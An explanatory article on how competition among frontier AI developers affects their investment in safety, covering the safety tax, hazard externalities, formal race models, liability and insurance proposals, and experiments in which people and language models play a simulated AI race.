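# Competition between AI developers and their investment in safety

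## The race to advanced AI and what counts as safety investment

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models and compete to get and stay ahead. They also spend money, staff time and computing power, and sometimes wait months, to lower the chance that their models cause serious harm. Both efforts draw on the same budgets and chips, so the strength of the competition affects how much a company invests in safety, and that investment affects how well it competes. Researchers have modelled this connection since at least 2016. It became a public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support,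 and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in favour. The obstacle is that each company may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

The three leading developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached) in December 2026 are Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with ChatGPT and Google with Gemini. Meta, SpaceX, France's Mistral and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai follow. Developers compete first to build more capable models and to raise the capital this requires. Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock-market debut and a private placement, and Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks this has left OpenAI struggling to keep up. Developers also compete for customers, and Pejic puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Competition extends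 to staff, and Fortune reported in December that Anthropic's Amodei asks new hires to explain their decision to the rivals they turned down. Developers also seek influence over regulation. A draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected that it would have overridden a good deal of state law. A developer's strategic position is its overall standing in these areas of competition.

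### What developers spend on safety

Safety investment is money, staff, computing power or time that a developer spends to lower the chance that AI causes serious harm. Alignment research, probably the best-known kind, is work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, adds synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns, so that the model is better aligned before later training refines it. Developers also invest in safeguards against misuse, because some users will ask for dangerous things however well aligned the model is. One such safeguard is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers.

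Much of the rest is closer to ordinary engineering and compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, gives examples of most of it. It credits OpenAI for testing its models with a broad set of evaluations and for letting outsiders examine them. Security work protects systems from attack and subversion, and Meta pays people who report flaws, including flaws that bear on catastrophic risks. Monitoring means watching what models and their users do after release, and OpenAI publishes regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted. Policy work tries to change the rules for everyone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that require developers to describe their safety practices, and argues that governments must now do more.

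Delaying a release is the form of safety investment that shows up least in a budget. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) include among the signs of a responsible developer a willingness to delay a system until it is shown to be safe and to abandon a project that cannot meet a high standard. A recent example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and did not release a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public until June 2026.

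Safety investment is hard to define because the same work often serves other purposes. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is safer and also sells better, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the general point that safety investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, when they tried to write a definition that could support a cap on the computing power companies devote to capabilities. A company under such a cap would have an incentive to relabel its capability research, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They also set aside small uses of computing power, which hardly affect the pace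 of progress.

### Spending, safety and claims

A developer's spending on safety, the safety of its systems and its statements about those systems are different things. People often infer one from another, and they are often wrong.

Few public figures show how much AI developers spend on safety, although spending should be the easiest measure of safety investment to establish. In September 2026, Anthropic began to report, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10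 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, but the 6 percent share does not apply to that total because it covers only research computing.

The share of computing power that a company devotes to safety depends on what is counted as safety and what total it is measured against. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offers a template disclosure for a hypothetical company that puts 64 percent of its computing power into capability research, 4 percent into other research such as safety, 4 percent into safeguard classifiers and most of the remainder into serving customers. The company could accurately report its safety share as 4 percent by counting the other research against all computing power, about 6 percent by counting it against research alone, or 8 percent by counting both the other research and the classifiers against all computing power.

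Other proxies are weaker still. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked negligible beside the money going into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts published papers instead, and warns at the outset that the count may not reflect what we really want to know. Companies can publish little of what they do, or publish their safety work and keep their capability work secret.

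Safety is harder to observe than spending. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes how aligned a model appears in evaluations, how aligned it appears after an audit, and how aligned it is when all its failures are counted, including those nobody has found. The third is what matters, but nobody observes it directly because even an audit can miss failures. A better test score may mean that the model is safer or that the test no longer detects its failures.

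Developers also make claims about safety in published frameworks, pledges to pause and speeches by executives. These claims can differ from both safety results and spending. The *AI Safety Index* gave Meta, which has published a safety framework, a C- for framework quality, and Alibaba Cloud, which has not, a D-. On current harms, Meta got a D- and Alibaba Cloud a C-. That domain includes safety benchmarks but also covers matters such as privacy and military use, so it does not measure only how safe the models are. Neither grade measures what either company spent. At xAI, the maker of Grok, the gap is between claims and spending, because it also published a relatively full framework but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

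### The safety tax

Besides paying people to make a system safer, a developer usually gives up some speed, performance or revenue. These losses are called the safety tax.

Engineers tend to use the term more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the general ability a model loses when developers train it further on safety examples, and treats some loss as inevitable. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and better safety went with a larger loss of ability. *Alignment Pretraining* reports only a marginal loss from its method. It also counts the difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, and predicts that developers will adopt techniques that are easy to implement and reduce ability little. The size of the tax evidently depends on the technique. A technique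 can also appear to have a small tax because it does little for safety, so a fair comparison fixes the level of safety first and then measures the capability lost in reaching it, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proposes.

For a company, the tax includes much more than lower test scores. Askell and colleagues list the time and money spent on testing, the products a company declines to build, and the possible loss of a first-mover advantage. The first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce talent, data and hardware before others do. They add that this advantage may not exist, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that outweighs the benefits of being first, a developer loses much less by delaying.

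A developer also has some choice about which part of its business gives up computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, so extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two. If it comes from customers, the company loses service revenue now but reaches each level of capability on schedule. If it comes from capability research, the company reaches each level later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In Gan's scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking computing power from customers lowers that chance to 51 percent, within a percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. In this model, then, most of the achievable reduction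 in risk does not require slowing capability research. But the model assumes that a regulator sets the budget. A single company that rationed its customers to free up computing power for safety would presumably lose some of them to rivals.

### The hazard externality

A developer bears most of its own safety tax, while much of the benefit goes to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason why companies may invest too little in safety, since many of the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. The same problem arises with speed. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others, which the developer therefore doesn't take into account.

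Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue, about $5.7 billion a month, could delay a new model for another month of testing, but would lose a tenth of that month's revenue, or $570 million. Suppose the extra testing would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the disaster would cause $2 trillion of damage, including $200 billion to the developer. (Every figure except the monthly revenue is invented.) The extra testing is then worth $2 billion to the world, but only $200 million to the developer. Because that is less than the $570 million it would lose, a developer that considers only its own finances releases the model without the extra testing. Some of the $570 million is not a loss to the world, because customers would have spent it with a competitor.

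Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal developers, where a catastrophe that starts at any one of them destroys what all three own. He asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, the total risk over the whole period of development, before a developer will accept the delay. If a common rule bound all three, the threshold would be 0.25 percent, which is the cost of receiving the eventual profits a month later. A developer that decides alone bears all of that cost but counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so its threshold is three times as high, at 0.75 percent. Gan calls the difference of half a percentage point the hazard externality.

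Competition for first place then raises the threshold to about 8.3 percent. In symbols, a racing developer accepts the month only if it reduces hazard by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N = 3$ is the number of developers, $r = 0.25\%$ the monthly discount rate, $\pi = 0.5$ the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and $\kappa = 0.075$ a measure of how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning. The first term is the 0.75 percent; the second adds 7.5. One should not lean too hard on that second number. Gan did not measure $\kappa$. He chose it so that developers in the model would put half their computing power into capability research, and the large contribution from the contest follows in good part from that choice.

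The model also understates the externality because it counts only the danger developers share among themselves and leaves out losses to the public. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end for both. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the wider losses into account.

### Competitive pressure

Gan's second term depends on how much a developer improves its chances by moving faster. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, uses the same idea to define competitive pressure in general. In his definition, competitive pressure is how much one more unit of effort raises a developer's probability of winning if its rival's effort stays the same. It is zero if the outcome depends only on chance, and nearly zero for a developer very far ahead or behind. It is greatest when rivals are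 close.

Gan's formula for the contest gives a rough estimate of how much a head start matters. With his value of $\kappa$, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by about 1.08. Gaining a month raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 51.9 percent if it is level with its rival, but only from 93.7 to 94.1 percent if it is already three years ahead. A month of extra testing therefore lowers the chance of winning more than four times as much for a developer that is level as for one three years ahead. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finish line, and that companies in such a race still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

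Competitive pressure and the hazard externality are different problems, and either can exist without the other. Dafoe argues that competitors may rationally accept more danger even when they alone would suffer from it. They are like bidders who waste money trying to outbid each other in an auction where everyone pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Raising one competitor's chance of winning lowers another's, so they put more into winning than is good for them as a group. When the danger also falls on outsiders, the result can be much worse.

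Dafoe observes that competition will also lead developers to invest in safety if it is an important part of winning. The worry is about the part of safety that does nothing for performance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect the forward-looking research that catastrophic risks call for. Some people in the industry are more pessimistic, and told Mills (2026) for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. If they are right, developers face a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because its rivals might. Others hope for a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice pushes the rest to match it.

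Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon could support the view that spending and sacrifices for safety handicap a developer in the race, or the view that they give it an advantage. The company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract, which at the time was simply a financial loss. Yet Anthropic now receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, according to a figure Pejic cites, and it competes for staff partly on its reputation. It is hard to know whether the refusal helped with either.

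## Why competition can push safety spending down

The argument that competition lowers safety investment rests on four premises:

1. The first developer to reach very advanced AI gains far more than those that arrive later.
2. Safety work slows a developer down, which is part of the safety tax.
3. A developer bears only part of the harm that its haste may cause.
4. A developer that holds back cannot rely on its rivals to hold back too.

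If all four hold, each developer invests less in safety than they would all choose if they could decide together, and the result is a race to the bottom. This can happen even if no developer is reckless or mistaken about the danger. A developer may know that everyone is moving too fast and still find that if it slowed down alone, it would only lose the lead.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and we can't tell from the verbal argument how much safety is lost to competition or which premise matters most. Formal models let us work out both, if we accept their assumptions.

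### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

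A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team's enmity $e$, between 0 and 1, measures how much it minds losing. If a rival builds a safe AI, that outcome is worth $1 - e$ to the losing team. A team with no enmity does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the most capable team is ahead of the next by $\Delta$. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer. To do so, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

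$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it chooses complete safety.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has a capability of 0.6, and the enmity between them is 0.5. A leads by 0.3, so it sets its safety at 0.6 and accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster. If A raised its safety to 0.8, B could win with a safety level just under 0.5. B would value that outcome at almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 for letting A win. If the enmity were 1, A's safety would drop to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 percent. If the enmity stayed at 0.5 but A's lead shrank to 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. A's safety level depends on the size of its lead, and its absolute capability makes no difference.

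More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer in capability. More information can also make it more dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
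|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it must take risks to win. A leader that knows a rival is close behind can take few precautions if it wants to stay ahead. Teams that know neither choose more safety. More teams usually add danger, but not when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. For example, with capabilities spread between 0 and 4 instead of 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

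The model's formula for the score assumes that safety slows development, so the model cannot be evidence for that claim. It is more useful for showing how much depends on the size of the winner's prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by all developers to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose A and B each pledge half the prize, and regard a donation to these causes as 20 percent as bad as a disaster. The pledge reduces their effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28, which is less than A's lead, so A now takes full precautions. The expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for A and from 0.3 to 0.65 for B, because avoiding the disaster is worth more to them than the money given away. The pledge works only if developers trust each other to keep it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a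 winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise.

### More companies and more resources

The danger also depends on how many companies share the industry's resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays arrival. When more companies share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

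Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI. In an account of the work published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. If one firm develops AGI alone, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, so a second firm that stays out expects to lose 80. If the second firm joins, both hurry, and the chance rises to 45 percent. Winning the race is then worth −35 on average (55 percent of 100 minus 45 percent of 200), and losing it is worth −90. With an even chance of winning, the second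 firm expects to lose 62.5, which is better than losing 80. Both firms therefore race, even though both would prefer that nobody built AGI.

The critical market size also determines whether restricting resources such as computing power makes AGI safer. When the market has more firms than this, giving each firm more resources makes AGI both earlier and more dangerous, so a restriction reduces the danger. When it has fewer, extra resources still bring AGI forward but make it safer, presumably because firms that expect to gain from AGI have more reason to protect that gain. Restricting their computing power would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. A government considering a cap would need to know whether the market was above or below the critical size, which depends partly on the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree about that chance.

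Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in safety as well as capability. In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to welcome regulation because, as UChicago Harris reports, a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety to keep up. A chief executive may therefore be acting consistently when warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation while spending billions on faster development.

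### How much faster developers race

Gan uses his model of three developers to estimate how much faster they advance than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a research share, the fraction of its computing power that goes to capability research, and keeps to it throughout. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Competition therefore makes developers less safe by leaving safety researchers less time, not by reducing safety's share of computing power.

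Delay has two opposite effects on the danger. Safety researchers learn more, and each month of learning reduces the hazard at every later stage by about 8 percent. But the developer also spends longer running models that could already cause a catastrophe. The value of a month is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay:

$$V(x) = \frac{H'(x)}{\tau(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the research share, $H'(x)$ is the hazard added by a small increase in that share, and $\tau(x)$ is the number of months the same increase saves. At a research share of 50 percent, the extra learning from a month of delay removes about 11 percent of hazard and the extra exposure adds back less than 3 percent, so the month is worth 8.3 percent. Each further month of delay is worth less. Racing developers stop slowing down when a month is worth 8.3 percent, which is their threshold for accepting more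 delay. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff keeps slowing them until the value falls to 0.25 percent.

The results for four arrangements are as follows. (The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
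| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The contest for first place accounts for more of the danger on average than the hazard externality does, but its share depends on which is removed first. Ending the contest first achieves 91 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Ending it when each developer already counts all the danger from its own research contributes only 39 percent, which makes the average 65 percent. The two forces multiply each other, since a developer that counts a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to that danger. In a second version with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the hazard externality matters more.

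In the main version of the model, adding developers makes the race faster. Two developers choose a research share of 11 percent and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five put everything except their safety share into research and face an 81 percent chance. This version assumes that each developer's hazard shrinks as others join. If it stays the same instead, developers may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

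A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, and it would presumably be hard to maintain for almost six years. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also leaves much of the danger. In Gan's model, making every developer give 25 percent of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. The gap is large because racing developers put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research. This is risk compensation, or taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step seem less dangerous. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because it leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs, so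 they lose nothing by abandoning their customers. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, and expects that it will not slow the race.

Restraint by one developer achieves little more. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly promise to do so. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is less. His main scenario sets the ratio at exactly three, where a small cut does not change rivals'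 pace.

In Gan's model, full open source would remove both reasons for racing. If all developers published every capability finding at once, they would share one frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also raise the danger for the whole group at the same rate as it brought forward everyone's arrival, so each would weigh the full danger. Developers would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without one. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also reaches foreign rivals. Gan also counts only the danger of misaligned AI, not what criminals might do with published capabilities. The result is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because knowing how capable a rival is can intensify a race when developers don't share all their findings.

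The 18 months and 75 percent for racing developers are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He then assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate and a 50 percent research share, and fitted the contest to that share. The model therefore shows how developers would respond to other arrangements if the starting scenario were right, but not that competition has made AI development almost four times as fast as it should be. Its results also depend heavily on safety research making progress over time. If the researchers learned nothing, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development.

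The calibration fails in some plausible cases. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces a 50 percent research share. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. Developers still race in both cases. When the risk is low, impatience and the hazard externality push them past 50 percent even without a contest. When the takeoff takes 12 months and the contest is as strong as before, they choose 95 percent.

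A more basic limit is that each developer picks one research share and never changes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, two firms adjust their speed as a safety threshold rises and can sometimes hold back together.

### When developers have enough at stake

A company has a financial reason to prevent accidents that would cost it more than preventing them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. In his model, several companies use a language model from one provider, and each pays for the accidents its own chatbot causes. Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others.

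The provider, which corresponds to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, may still invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits all the companies that use the model, but it receives only part of their gains because it has to negotiate a fee with each. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would raise investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. He leaves catastrophic risks out of his analysis, so the favourable effect of competition may not extend to them.

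For larger dangers, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, calculate how likely a developer's own ruin must be before it chooses safety. Pairs of developers race for one large prize. Those that ignore precautions work $s$ times as fast, but each loses everything with probability $p$. Two unsafe developers therefore earn $s(1-p)$ in the time that two safe ones earn 1, and both would be better off safe if

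$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

This is not enough to make them safe, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. In the model, developers tend to imitate whoever is more successful, and safety spreads in this way only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If ignoring precautions makes developers 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are a 33 percent and a 78 percent chance of ruin. Between them, developers ignore precautions even though they would all do better if everyone took them. Below 33 percent, they do better if everyone ignores precautions, though this counts only the developers' own payoffs. A company is very unlikely to continue with a project that it believes has a 78 percent chance of ruining it, so in a short race for a large prize, fear of its own losses will rarely be enough to make a developer careful.

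The results change if the prize is far away, because developers then depend more on what they earn at each stage and would lose that income in a setback. At a 60 percent risk of ruin, unsafe developers take over in a short race, while safe developers and those that copy their rival's last move take over in a long one. The race-to-the-bottom argument is therefore much stronger if AI development is a short race to one decisive breakthrough than if it is a long competition for customers.

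Governments can increase a developer's stake by making it liable for harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, calculate the right amount for a company without competitors that is deciding when to release an AI system. If the system is safe, the company earns 1 and consumers gain $C$. If it is unsafe, society suffers damage $D$, of which the company pays $L$. The company releases it at the best time for society if

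$$L = \frac{D}{1 + C}.$$

A developer that had to pay for all the damage from a disaster would be too cautious, because it receives only part of the benefit from its AI. It has the right incentive when its share of the damage equals its share of the benefit. If consumers gain nine times as much as the developer earns, it should pay $200 billion of a $2 trillion disaster. If they gain only four times as much, it should pay $400 billion.

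Competition can lead to early release even when liability is set correctly. Suppose a safe system earns $100 million a year, an unsafe one costs $420 million in liability, and the chance that it is unsafe is 20 percent. Releasing it now brings an expected loss of $4 million in the first year, while a year of testing would reveal for certain whether it is safe. A company on its own would wait. Now add a rival with a similar system and a 72 percent chance that both are safe. If the first to release would keep 60 percent of the market in the second year instead of 50, its head start is worth $7.2 million, which is more than the expected loss. The rival makes the same calculation, so both release early, neither gets a head start, and together they are $4 million worse off. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning follows the model.)

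This pressure grows if the systems are built in similar ways, because it is then more likely that both are safe and that a head start will be valuable. But Choi and colleagues also find cases where competition makes companies too slow to release their systems. If internal testing is poor and the systems are very similar, each company may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what goes wrong.

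Liability deters racing only if it falls on the company that causes the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter developers from racing, but that well-designed private liability can. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so the company would presumably have to pay beforehand, for example through insurance premiums.

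*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes mandatory insurance against catastrophic risks, partly because many AI companies probably see falling behind competitors as a greater threat to their survival than a rare and uncertain legal claim. Insurers do not have to choose between safety and capability research, so they could insist on minimum precautions that a developer racing its competitors would be tempted to skip. The strictness of those precautions would depend heavily on liability law and on how the government designed the insurance requirement.

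## Whether competition has reduced safety effort in practice

The formal models show how competition could reduce safety investment, but not whether it has. Experiments can test whether people respond to a rival as the models assume, and company records can show whether safety effort has fallen. Both give some support to the claim that competition reduces safety effort, but they don't settle it, mainly because neither compares developers that face a close rival with similar developers that don't.

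### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment in which online participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it took nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

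The winner's chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which it had acted unsafely. If it had acted unsafely in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair's group. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk, but if the companies tied, both did.

These rules give the three groups very different incentives. The table shows each player's expected earnings in a race of average length, calculated from the rules, and how often participants acted unsafely from the second round on.

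| Maximum chance of a setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

At the highest risk, two players who always acted unsafely would expect to earn almost 90% less than two safe players, yet participants still acted unsafely more than half the time. Acting unsafely is tempting because a player only has to be slightly less safe than its rival to win. In a nine-round race at the highest risk, a player whose rival never acts unsafely can raise its expected earnings from 59 to about 99 points by acting unsafely once.

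Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. People acted unsafely about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. Their appetite for risk, measured with a gambling task, did not predict how they raced. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, acted less safely than the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

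The findings about rivalry are weaker evidence because they come from exploratory analysis done after these results. They rest on 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. A player who had just acted safely had 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if a rival had just acted unsafely, enough to turn an even chance into 65 percent. Some of this may reflect pairs that were less careful from the start. In a second analysis that allows for such differences, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

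The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just acted safely, each step by which a player trailed multiplied their odds of acting unsafely by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result was barely significant in one of the two full models and not significant in the other. Among players who had just acted unsafely, however, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no sign that trailing players took more risks. This may be partly because people who habitually act unsafely get ahead by doing so.

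### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

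The models played very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at high risk. As the table above shows, this is the more profitable policy for two players who always act alike. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's next choice, with 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model. It had about the same weight for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race.

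People also varied much more than any one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the human players, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. In an evolutionary model where players copy successful strategies, unsafe moves make up 99 percent of choices at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest, but the human players' share of unsafe moves hardly changed with risk. If company leaders behave like these players, raising the penalty for a disaster may slow a race less than formal models suggest.

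Adding rivals had no consistent effect on how safely the language models acted. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this test cannot isolate whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

The models' choices are doubtful evidence of how companies behave. Pham and colleagues found that describing a model's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse could raise its rate of unsafe moves by at least 50 percentage points. The models also may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time.

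### From the game to real companies

The human experiment supports one assumption behind the race-to-the-bottom argument, that people need not be reckless to race unsafely. Participants with little inclination to gamble raced much like the rest, and many risked their own winnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment cannot show how much competition reduces safety, because they varied only the risk and every participant had a rival. To measure the effect of competition, they would need a second group that earned similar rewards for speed but had no rival.

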